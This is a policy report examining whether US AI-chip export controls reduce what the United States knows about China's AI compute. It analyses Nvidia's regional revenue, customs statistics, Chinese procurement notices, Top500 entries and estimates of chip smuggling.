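# Do chip export controls reduce what the United States knows about China's AI compute?

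## What is the dispute, and what does it mean to see a country's AI compute?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, which are processors built for training or running AI models. The best known are the A100, H100 and H200 from the American company Nvidia, and the main Chinese line is Huawei's Ascend series. Compute is the computing power available for AI, measured by the number of chips or their combined performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. The Biden administration imposed the main controls in October 2022. It wanted to hold back Chinese AI and supercomputing and to stop China from making its own high-end chips, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, published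 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

People disagree about how chip export controls affect what the United States knows about China's AI compute, though most of the debate over the controls is about whether they slow China down. Chinese firms once bought Nvidia's best chips openly, so an American company had records of the sales. Today these firms get some of their compute from smuggled chips, chips made in China, or computing time rented from data centres abroad. Some argue that the controls have made Chinese compute harder to count, while others argue that the licences and criminal investigations that came with the controls give the US government information it did not get when the chips were sold freely.

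### Counting chips

The number of chips a country has is a poor measure of its computing power, because chips differ so much in speed. BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same processing speed, by adding up the TPP of every chip and dividing by 16,000. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore roughly 2,400, and a million H20s come to about 150,000 H100e.

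The conversion to H100e measures only processing speed, but the speed of running a finished model for its users (inference) often depends on how fast memory can feed the processor. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that Nvidia cut the number of processing cores in the H20 but gave it fast memory, which suits it to inference. The H100e figure for a stock of H20s therefore understates how useful they are for inference. Two estimates of Chinese compute can also differ simply because they use different units. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, gave Huawei's output in equivalents of the B300, a later and faster Nvidia chip.

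### The controls in order

- October 2022. BIS barred exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or more so, the line that CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes (CFR is the Council on Foreign Relations). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchange data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and sold those.
- October 2023. BIS redrew the line using TPP and performance density (TPP relative to the chip's area), and so caught the A800 and H800. Sellers also had to notify BIS before exporting certain chips just below the line, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* sets out, and to get a licence before sending controlled chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. Nvidia then brought out the H20.
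- April 2025. BIS required a licence for the H20. By July the government had assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), and in August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
- December 2025 and January 2026. President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.
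- November 2026. BIS issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s.

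The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule.

As this list shows, "the controls" have put different chips under different rules at different times. A Chinese internet company could buy A800s in early 2023 without anyone's permission. For the same company to buy H200s in 2026, its supplier must hold a licence, and the company cannot lawfully import Nvidia's most advanced chips at all. The difference matters for what the United States knows, because licensing creates new paperwork, while prohibition creates none and gives buyers the strongest reason to go elsewhere. It is easy to confuse these effects when arguing about the controls as a whole.

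### What there is to know, and who knows it

Visibility here means how accurately an observer knows the quantity, type, location, owner and use of China's AI chips. In practice, a source can show some of these and not others. An Nvidia invoice shows the quantity and type of chip and the first buyer, but that buyer may be a distributor, and the chips may end up in another city or country. Procurement notices can be good evidence of the owner and use of the chips they cover, but they provide next to no evidence of how many chips China has. For example, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) drew on Chinese military procurement documents that reportedly show the armed forces planning to use Nvidia chips in units that develop nuclear weapons, conduct cyberattacks and design war games.

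Location may be the easiest of the five to hide. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, suggests that China could put large clusters of chips next to aluminium smelters or hydroelectric plants, where ordinary industrial use would mask their power consumption. He is describing what a Chinese planner might do, and he has no known example of it.

Regulators can see more of a country's AI compute than the public can. The public has company accounts, customs statistics, court papers, procurement notices and journalism. Regulators also have the filings that companies must make, such as licence applications, which BIS does not normally publish. Some of this information can later become public. In late 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records showing that BIS had approved sales of about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, a figure reported in The Korea Times'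 *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

Intelligence agencies have sources that neither of the others has. Most of what they know is secret, but some of their legal powers are public. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, though they have the technical means. Outsiders cannot tell whether any agency uses the Act against Chinese AI developers, or what it has learned. Public evidence can show only part of what the intelligence agencies know, so the US government may be able to count China's chips even if the public cannot.

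There are a few indirect signs of how much the government knows. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, urged the Director of National Intelligence to make collection for export enforcement a top priority and to set up a joint analysis team with the Commerce Department. Lawfare published a proposal to place intelligence specialists alongside BIS's legal and technical staff. Informed outsiders would be unlikely to push for these changes if they believed BIS already had a full count, though they may not know either. Officials also occasionally give figures in public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. Such a figure may rest on secret sources or on the same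 trade estimates available to everyone else.

### The four channels

Chinese firms get compute in four ways: they buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled foreign chips, buy chips made in China, and rent chips in data centres outside China. Smuggling often involves diversion, in which a middleman takes chips sold lawfully to, say, a Malaysian company and sends them to a buyer the seller had no permission to supply. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese firms bought large volumes of chips legally, bought others illegally, and used the cloud to get round the chip controls.

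Each channel leaves different records. A legal purchase appears in the seller's accounts and normally in customs data. A diverted chip appears there too, but under the wrong country. Chinese companies and the Chinese state hold the records of Huawei chips. A rental is recorded in a contract between a data centre and its customer, and for years neither had to report it to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's earlier advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

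Renting also makes it harder to define China's AI compute. A Chinese company might train a model on Nvidia chips that a Malaysian firm owns and houses in Malaysia. A count of chips in China would leave these out, but for most purposes the relevant measure is the compute available to Chinese AI developers, which includes them.

Published totals do not always cover all four channels. Harithas put China's stock at the end of 2025 at about 4.6 million AI chips (he also prints 4.8 million, but his components add up to the lower figure). That total combines 2.69 million chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei chips. He left out smuggled chips because he judged them too hard to quantify, and access to foreign clouds because it was beyond his paper's scope. Those two channels are the ones that would most worry someone who accepts the visibility argument.

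### The case that the controls cost knowledge

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Legal sales left records that someone in the United States could use.
2. The controls moved Chinese demand into smuggling, domestic production and renting abroad.
3. Those channels are harder to observe.
4. Nothing that the controls produce makes up for the loss.

It needs all four. Each is a matter of degree.

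Sales records best support the argument when it comes to the quantity and type of chips, since a company that sells a chip has to book the sale. They support it much less when it comes to who owns the chips and how they are used. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), complain that chips sold to China end up "disappearing into data centers with unknown users pursuing unknown goals." They were writing about the H20, a chip Nvidia sold lawfully. If they are right, the open market never revealed much beyond the first buyer, and there was less knowledge for the controls to destroy than the argument implies.

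The claim about demand is causal, and the history complicates it. Legal imports continued after 2022. AI Frontiers notes that in 2024 China reportedly still imported around a million Nvidia chips designed to fall below the export-control threshold. China's push for domestic production also predates the controls, since its government set the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of compute as an object of regulation, records the complaint that Washington acted too early and should have kept China dependent on foreign suppliers. It also records the reply that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. Some of the chips that Huawei now sells would have existed under any American policy, so only the additional ones count against the controls.

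Whether the other channels are harder to observe than direct sales depends on the channel and the observer. Smuggling does seem harder to observe, since CNAS could only estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Domestic production plausibly is too, given that Feith cites a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei's 2026 output. But an intelligence agency might learn more from a chip rented from an American cloud company than from one sold outright, because the chip stays in American hands, the provider has a continuing relationship with the customer, and the agency has a legal route to the provider's data. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason. Rented chips can therefore be fairly easy or almost impossible to observe, depending on who runs the data centre and where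 it is.

That leaves the premise that nothing makes up for the loss, and here the other side has an argument of its own.

### The case that the controls produce knowledge

1. An open sale required no named end user, the organisation that will actually work with the chips.
2. An export licence requires the seller to name the goods, the quantity and the buyer, and recent rules ask for a good deal more.
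3. Compulsory reports and prosecutions bring out facts about the channels that licences do not cover.
4. So the US government knows more than it would if it had let the sales run.

Export rules now require sellers to hand over more information. Under the January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS requires an applicant to list remote end users who are in China or have an ultimate parent company there. Customs forms never collected the names of companies using a chip over a network. A third-party laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The November 2026 rule extends the paperwork to renting. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*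 (2026) describes monthly reports on shipments to American-owned sites in five countries.

A declaration in a licence file may be precise but false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical ways to check where chips are and what they do, observes that export controls assume the ability to verify end use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep barred users out of the cloud, but do not provide any of these abilities. The Congressional Research Service also notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed end users in China.

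Beijing may also block disclosure by Chinese buyers. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies meet some of the H200 conditions, including the requirement to reveal customers. If he is right, requiring the information prevents the legal sale that would have provided it, and the buyer turns to a channel with no reporting requirement.

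Prosecutions are also only a partial gain in knowledge. A court case can reveal details of a smuggling route that no sales ledger would contain. But the smuggling exists because of the ban, and an open sale would have recorded some of what investigators work hard to recover, such as the number and type of chips and who bought them. Shivakumar and his co-authors at CSIS add that the cases they describe came to light by chance, which they take to suggest that there is more smuggling than these cases show.

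The two arguments can both be partly right. Open sales gave a decent count of chips but little information about who used them. Licences provide more information about users, but only for chips that pass through licensing. Someone who cares about the national total may reasonably conclude that the controls reduced what the United States knows, while an official trying to keep chips away from a military laboratory thinks they increased it. The public may also know less than before while BIS knows more, since licence files go to BIS and ordinarily stay there.

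### Who holds these views

Hardly anyone makes the visibility argument in full; it is mentioned in passing to support other reasons for selling chips to China. Triolo comes closest. He writes that a middle course on chip sales would preserve American "market presence and visibility", and he lists reduced visibility among the results of the controls since 2022. He also reports that supporters of H200 sales say engagement preserves "U.S. insight into China's evolving AI ecosystem".

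The mechanism he describes is narrower than those phrases suggest. The October 2022 rules restricted what American citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese chip factories, American firms withdrew their staff, and the industry no longer knew what was happening inside Chinese chipmaking and toolmaking. CSIS similarly says that chip and equipment makers with a smaller presence in China are reportedly less able to follow the country's chip industry. This is a serious loss for anyone trying to estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei can make, but it matters little for estimating how many Nvidia chips are in Chinese data centres. The loss also fell first on companies, whose knowledge was useful to Washington only once it reached an official.

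Triolo sketches a middle course that would keep licences for the strongest chips and add "flexible guardrails and transparency mechanisms" for the rest, rather than return to the open market of 2021. Under that proposal, records would come from both legal sales and regulation. The dispute is then over which controls reduce what the United States knows, and compared with which alternative.

The argument about visibility rarely comes up in the debate over chip sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mainly made a market argument, which the Korea Times summarises as the claim that sales make Chinese firms dependent on American technology, while bans push Chinese rivals to improve. Brookings argued against the bans on similar grounds in 2025 and did not mention what American agencies would know. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, which replies to critics of the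 controls and names Triolo, treats the claim that the controls backfire, for example by speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency, as the most common argument for loosening them.

Defenders of regulation state the counterclaim more directly, though they too usually have a particular rule in mind. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says that requiring certain exported chips to come from approved designers gives BIS "more visibility of the exporting fab's customers" (a fab is a chip factory). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) observed that Chinese users could reach controlled chips through the cloud "without any formal mechanism for oversight" and called better visibility a precondition for acting at all. It proposed know-your-customer checks, which require a seller or data centre to establish who its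 customers are and who owns them. However, when BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it gave the purpose as preventing circumvention, which makes the information a by-product of a policy aimed at denial.

Tan doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He suggests that the government may have deliberately left the cloud unregulated because doing so gave it "a window into the activities of Chinese tech companies". He calls the value of that information an open question, and he thinks Congress should weigh it before restricting access. He makes the clearest statement that a control could reduce what the intelligence agencies learn, but he is discussing restrictions on renting compute, which BIS had not yet imposed when he wrote.

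### What the knowledge is for

The most immediate use of knowing China's compute is in setting the controls themselves. CFR argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, a claim that depends on an estimate of Chinese output. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that the rules should protect America's lead in total compute, which officials could not do without knowing China's total. Another use is warning, since Harithas expects that the United States may discover major Chinese advances only one to two years after the fact. A third is avoiding misjudgement in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who find falling behind unacceptable could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. *Falling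 Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar in a laboratory game, where participants chose each round between safe development and unsafe development, which gave a larger immediate reward and faster progress. Unsafe choices grew out of early momentum, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind, more than out of a taste for risk. The game is weak evidence about governments, but a government that overestimates its rival's compute could feel the same fear without cause. Finally, any agreement to limit AI development would need checking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that chips are a natural thing to check because they are countable and come from few suppliers, but it also names obstacles: untracked compute, AI chips housed with ordinary computers or in sensitive military sites, and countries that build their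 own chip supply.

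## What did sales, customs and purchase records show, and what do they show now?

The visibility argument assumes that people outside China could once learn from ordinary commercial records how much AI compute the country had. Before October 2022, anyone could read Nvidia's accounts, trade statistics, the purchase notices of Chinese public bodies, and the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Nobody compiled these records to count AI chips, and some revealed much more than others.

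### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue by country every quarter. It used to assign each sale to the country of the customer's billing address, but in the quarter ending in October 2025 it switched to the country of the customer's headquarters. *Segment Information* (2026), a note to Nvidia's annual accounts, restates the two previous years on the new basis. The table compares the two series. The billing figures come from Nvidia's earlier annual reports, and *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, from the data site Bullfincher, reproduces the figures from two of them. The figures for China include Hong Kong, and Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

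| Fiscal year | China by billing address | Share of revenue | China by customer headquarters | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3.9bn | 23% | | |
| 2022 | $7.1bn | 26% | | |
| 2023 | $5.8bn | 21% | | |
| 2024 | $10.3bn | 17% | $12.3bn | 20% |
| 2025 | $17.1bn | 13% | $25.0bn | 19% |
| 2026 | | | $19.7bn | 9% |

In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) took another $12.4 billion from customers with Chinese headquarters, about 7 percent of its revenue.

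Under the new method, China's share barely changed, and sales to Chinese companies in fiscal 2025 were $7.9 billion higher than in the billing figures. The accounts available in early 2025 had shown China's share falling from 17 to 13 percent in a year, which could have led readers to conclude that the controls were squeezing Chinese buyers out.

Much of the missing revenue had probably been recorded under Singapore. Under the old method, Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market in fiscal 2025, at $23.7 billion. Nvidia explained at the time that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods shipped there. The restated accounts have no line for Singapore, and all of "Other" comes to only $4.4 billion, so at least $19 billion of the Singapore invoices must have gone to companies based in the United States, Taiwan or China.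 In total, the restatement moved about $27 billion out of Singapore and the smaller countries, with a net $16 billion going to the United States, $8 billion to China and $3 billion to Taiwan. Nobody could have worked this out from the published accounts until late 2025.

The new method also has flaws, because it assigns revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer, which is often a company that builds servers for someone else. If a Chinese internet company buys its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the chips count as Taiwanese revenue. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe, but it does not say where the other 24 percent went. The China figure can also include chips that go to other countries, such as those a Chinese computer maker puts into servers for a German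 buyer or those a Chinese company buys for a data centre in Malaysia. Counting the Malaysian data centre makes the figure a better measure of what Chinese developers can use but a worse measure of what is in China, and the published figure doesn't separate chips in China from chips elsewhere.

Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of AI chips. Nvidia sells gaming graphics cards, networking equipment and car chips too, and it has never published a regular breakdown of its Chinese sales by product. This was a serious problem before the controls. In fiscal 2022, gaming still brought in more money worldwide than data centres did ($12.5 billion against $10.6 billion), so a good part of that year's $7.1 billion from China may have come from gaming products.

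Nvidia's China revenue can be a poor guide to the number of AI chips reaching China. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) recorded $4.55 billion in revenue from China but stated that it had shipped no data-centre chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, to the country. In the next quarter, China revenue rose to $7.88 billion, while Hopper shipments to China stayed below 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. At least $7 billion of that quarter's China revenue therefore came from gaming cards, networking equipment, chips for Chinese companies' sites abroad, or servers on their way to other countries.

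When Nvidia reports sales of a single product, we can estimate fairly well how many chips it sold. It put its Hopper sales to China in the quarter to April 2025 at $4.6 billion, slightly under half of its China revenue for that quarter, and the H20 was the Hopper chip it could still sell there. Press reports gave the H20's price as $12,000 to $15,000. That makes roughly 310,000 to 380,000 chips, or 46,000 to 57,000 H100e, a narrow range for this subject. But Nvidia gave investors such figures because the controls had put those sales at risk. For the same reason, it said in late 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had been bringing in 20 to 25 percent of data-centre revenue. In this respect the public accounts became more informative about AI chips after 2022, though only about the ones Nvidia sold lawfully.

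Nvidia's latest accounts are still hard to reconcile with other evidence. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. But all the licensed sales Nvidia had recorded by October total less than $3.3 billion, or under $5,500 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or the count in Hong Kong is wrong, or it includes chips from other sellers.

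Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that Washington had approved ten buyers. If all ten had received that many, $2.4 billion would be $24,000 a chip, which is plausible. So the accounts fit deliveries of around 100,000 chips much better than 600,000. But this is a guess based on a dollar total that may include other Hopper products.

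### Customs statistics

Trade statistics are hard to use for counting AI chips, even though customs agencies record quantities as well as values. Nearly every trading country uses the same six-digit product codes, and none of them is for AI chips. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers, from an H100 to the chip in a washing machine. A processor mounted on a board usually falls under 8473.30, the code for computer parts and accessories, and a complete server under 8471.50, along with other processing units. The same H100 can cross one border as a bare chip, a second on a board and a third inside a server, so adding up the trade of several countries may count it three times.

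Analysts can partly work around this by dividing the value of imports by their quantity. If a month's imports under one code average $200,000 a unit, the units are probably AI servers, since an ordinary server costs far less. This works when expensive machines dominate a code, but not in a large, mixed trade like China's, where the average doesn't reveal a few thousand AI servers among millions of cheaper goods.

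American customs data have another gap, which predates the controls. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and other companies assemble most of the boards and servers in Asia. A server shipped from Taiwan to Shenzhen never enters the United States, so even a lawful sale doesn't appear in American export statistics. Exporters of controlled goods from American ports to China must file an electronic declaration naming the consignee, but most of Nvidia's trade with China had no reason to pass through American ports. The best public records of that trade were therefore those of Taiwan, Hong Kong and China.

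Trade figures from intermediate countries help show that goods have moved, but not where they ended up. Singapore is the clearest case. Its government told parliament in early 2025 that physical deliveries to the country made up about 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, compared with 18 percent by invoice. Anyone who mistook the invoices for shipments would have suspected an enormous diversion through Singapore. Malaysia's figures are harder to interpret because the country really is building large data centres. A jump in its server imports from Taiwan could mean local demand, Chinese tenants or goods in transit, and the import figures would look the same in all three cases.

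Hong Kong publishes its own trade statistics, including re-exports to the mainland. If 600,000 H200s did stop in Hong Kong, they should appear in its import figures but not in the mainland's. Nvidia reports Hong Kong and the mainland on one line, so its accounts can't be used to check this.

Chinese customs data still cover lawful imports, so the information lost since 2022 is about smuggled chips. American customs data on lawful sales have improved, because the H200 licences require testing that brings every chip through the United States, where Nvidia has to pay a 25 percent tariff on arrival. American customs now has an entry for each lawful shipment of these chips to China for the first time. There have been few shipments, however. Nvidia wrote in mid-2026 that Beijing had restricted the sales and that the company had made only a fraction of those its licences allowed.

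### Purchase notices

Chinese ministries, universities and military units put many of their purchases out to tender and publish the notices, which name the buyer.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, did the best-known work on the Chinese military's procurement records. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy went through more than 66,000 records published in 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. Only 8 percent of the 273 suppliers they identified were under American export controls or sanctions. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a follow-up by Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, identified 97 individual AI chips in 24 contracts from 2020. American companies, mainly Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi and Xilinx (now part of AMD), had designed nearly all of them. The sellers were usually Chinese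 middlemen.

The contracts showed that military units were buying American chips through ordinary distributors when the sales were open, and the distributors' suppliers may well not have known. But the ninety-seven chips would fit in about a dozen servers, while Chinese companies were buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia products. Military bodies leave sensitive purchases out of public notices, and the largest owners of AI chips in China, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are private companies that do not have to publish tenders.

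Access to the notices narrowed after 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in spring 2023 that Chinese authorities had told data companies to restrict foreigners' access to records, including company registrations, patents and procurement documents. The newspaper said one trigger was a series of American think-tank reports, including CSET's, that relied on such material. If so, Beijing restricted access partly because it was embarrassed by how well researchers had used the records. The export controls may have made publishing tenders riskier, since a tender could now lead to sanctions on the buyer or its supplier, but the controls did not by themselves remove the notices.

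Procurement notices continued to appear after the controls took effect. In January 2024 Reuters described more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies had obtained A100s, chips that had needed a licence since 2022. Tsinghua University alone had bought about 80 since the ban. Three months later Reuters found that ten Chinese organisations had acquired newly restricted Nvidia chips inside servers from Super Micro, Dell and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. In both cases the sellers were mostly little-known Chinese firms. For a later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou could still collect 2,857 AI-related defence contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The military documents that FDD cited in 2026 suggest that such records have remained available since.

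A Chinese university might openly advertise for a chip it can't lawfully import because American law binds the exporter and those who help it. The American restriction doesn't make the purchase illegal under Chinese rules, but a public body that skips its tender procedure may well break one. As long as that holds, some smuggled chips will appear in open records that name the buyer. These records have remained more available under the controls than the visibility argument implies, although they cover only a small part of the market.

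### The Top500

Of these records, the Top500 list of supercomputers is the most likely to support the claim that China has become less open. Operators voluntarily submit their machines, along with each machine's measured speed at solving a standard set of equations. China once had more entries than any other country, but its share has since fallen sharply. The table shows the number of Chinese entries alongside US measures, including additions to the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence.

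| Edition | Chinese entries | US measures since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 37 | February 2015: Entity List adds the National University of Defense Technology and centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin |
| November 2015 | 109 | |
| June 2020 | 226 | June 2019: Entity List adds the computer maker Sugon and a military-linked institute in Wuxi |
| November 2020 | 212 | |
| June 2021 | 186 | April 2021: Entity List adds seven more bodies, including centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou |
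| June 2022 | 173 | |
| November 2022 | 162 | October 2022: first AI chip controls |
| November 2023 | 104 | October 2023: tighter chip controls |
| November 2024 | 63 | |
| June 2025 | 47 | |

The first additions to the Entity List didn't stop China from submitting machines to the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. Its entries tripled within months, and in June 2016 a machine in Wuxi built on Chinese processors took first place. The decline began in the second half of 2020, two years before the chip controls and some months before the April 2021 additions to the Entity List. It became steeper after October 2022, when China began to lose up to 30 entries per edition. But each new edition pushes out the slowest machines, so a country that stops submitting disappears gradually over several years. By 2024 the organisers were noting that China had entered no new machines. Much of the later decline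 is what one would expect from Chinese operators' earlier decision to stop submitting.

Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helped found the list, has said repeatedly that China has machines fast enough for the top places but has chosen not to submit them, which he links to tensions with Washington. One such machine is a new Sunway system with about 42 million processor cores, which never appeared on the list. A Chinese team used it for a simulation that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Laboratories that have seen others punished have an obvious reason to keep their suppliers and the speed of their machines secret.

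American pressure plausibly caused the state centres to withdraw, but the Entity List fits the dates, and the chip controls came too late to have started the withdrawal. The visibility argument is that buyers move to channels that leave fewer records. Here, the owners of the machines stopped volunteering information, and some of those machines contained no American processors. A government that punishes organisations by name should expect them to share less, whatever it does about chip sales.

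The list was also a weak guide to AI compute, even in its best years. It ranks machines by their speed at the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need, while AI training uses lower precision. Many of the Chinese entries were groups of near-identical commercial servers, and the list described their operators only as an internet company or a cloud provider. Private companies in both America and China kept most of their big AI clusters off it. The withdrawal deprived outsiders of good information about China's national laboratories but made little difference to what they knew about companies such as ByteDance.

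### How good was the old view?

In early 2022, an American official trying to estimate how many AI chips China had could have learned from public records that Nvidia billed $7.1 billion in sales to China the year before. That figure included an unknown share of gaming cards and left out an unknown amount of Chinese purchases invoiced to other countries. Judging by later data from fiscal 2025, the error from those missing purchases alone could be as large as 46 percent. The official might have got the order of magnitude right, but would have found it hard to be more precise.

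The government could have learned more by asking companies for their records. Export rules already required companies to keep records of their transactions for five years and to produce them on request, whether or not a sale needed a licence. Nvidia's own sales records, a nearly complete count of first sales, were worth more than all the open records together and are the most valuable records that the controls put at risk. The government did not have this information, though it could have requested it.

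Even that ledger would have held little information about users. Most sales before October 2022 needed no licence, so no regulator held a list of end users, and Nvidia didn't have a full one either. Nvidia still has to use purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate its revenue from customers who buy through distributors and server makers.

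## How many chips have been smuggled into China, and how good are the estimates?

Nvidia's records include most smuggled chips but list them under the wrong country, and nobody records their later shipment to China. So analysts have to start from court papers, press investigations and online advertisements, then guess how much smuggling those sources miss.

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's supply of AI chips. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated this quantity in two ways, one starting from known cases of diversion and the other from the resale market in China. A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful trade outside China and then reach a user inside, usually through a dealer, so the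 two methods would give the same answer if both worked perfectly.

### Counting from the cases

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and journalism, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power: servers that Supermicro employees allegedly sold to a front company (141,000 H100e), and chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000 H100e). The next largest case involves about 10,000 chips, and the smallest involves a student with six A100s.

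Most of these allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the biggest cases separately. It assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips did. It then assumes that about 80 percent of what the sources allege is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 percent.

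The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent and a range that starts at 10 percent. Our own division, which is not in its report, shows how much the total depends on this rate. Before the discounts are applied, the same 282,000 observed H100e imply a total of about 350,000 if 80 percent of smuggling has come to light, 1.1 million if 25 percent has, and 2.8 million if only 10 percent has. If we apply the discounts and use the middle of every range, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random, gives a median of about 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

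Epoch AI gives the top of the detection range as 80 percent in its main text and 60 percent in a footnote. The simulation probably used 60, because the footnote's median of 24.5 percent is the geometric mean of 10 and 60, as expected with the lognormal distributions that Epoch AI uses elsewhere. Using 60 percent instead of 80 would raise the low end of the undiscounted total from 350,000 to 470,000.

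Epoch AI chose the 25 percent by analogy with estimates that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also relies on false paperwork. It adds that detection is easier than interception, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems right. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs had seized just over $25 million of AI chips in at least five linked cases by October 2026. That is about 1 percent of the value of the Supermicro servers.

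The analogy with tax is limited because a tax authority can measure what it usually misses by auditing taxpayers chosen at random, but nobody can inspect Chinese data centres at random. CNAS similarly points out that researchers could show Western chips were reaching the Russian army because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian weapons that contained them, and that there is no equivalent source of hardware in China.

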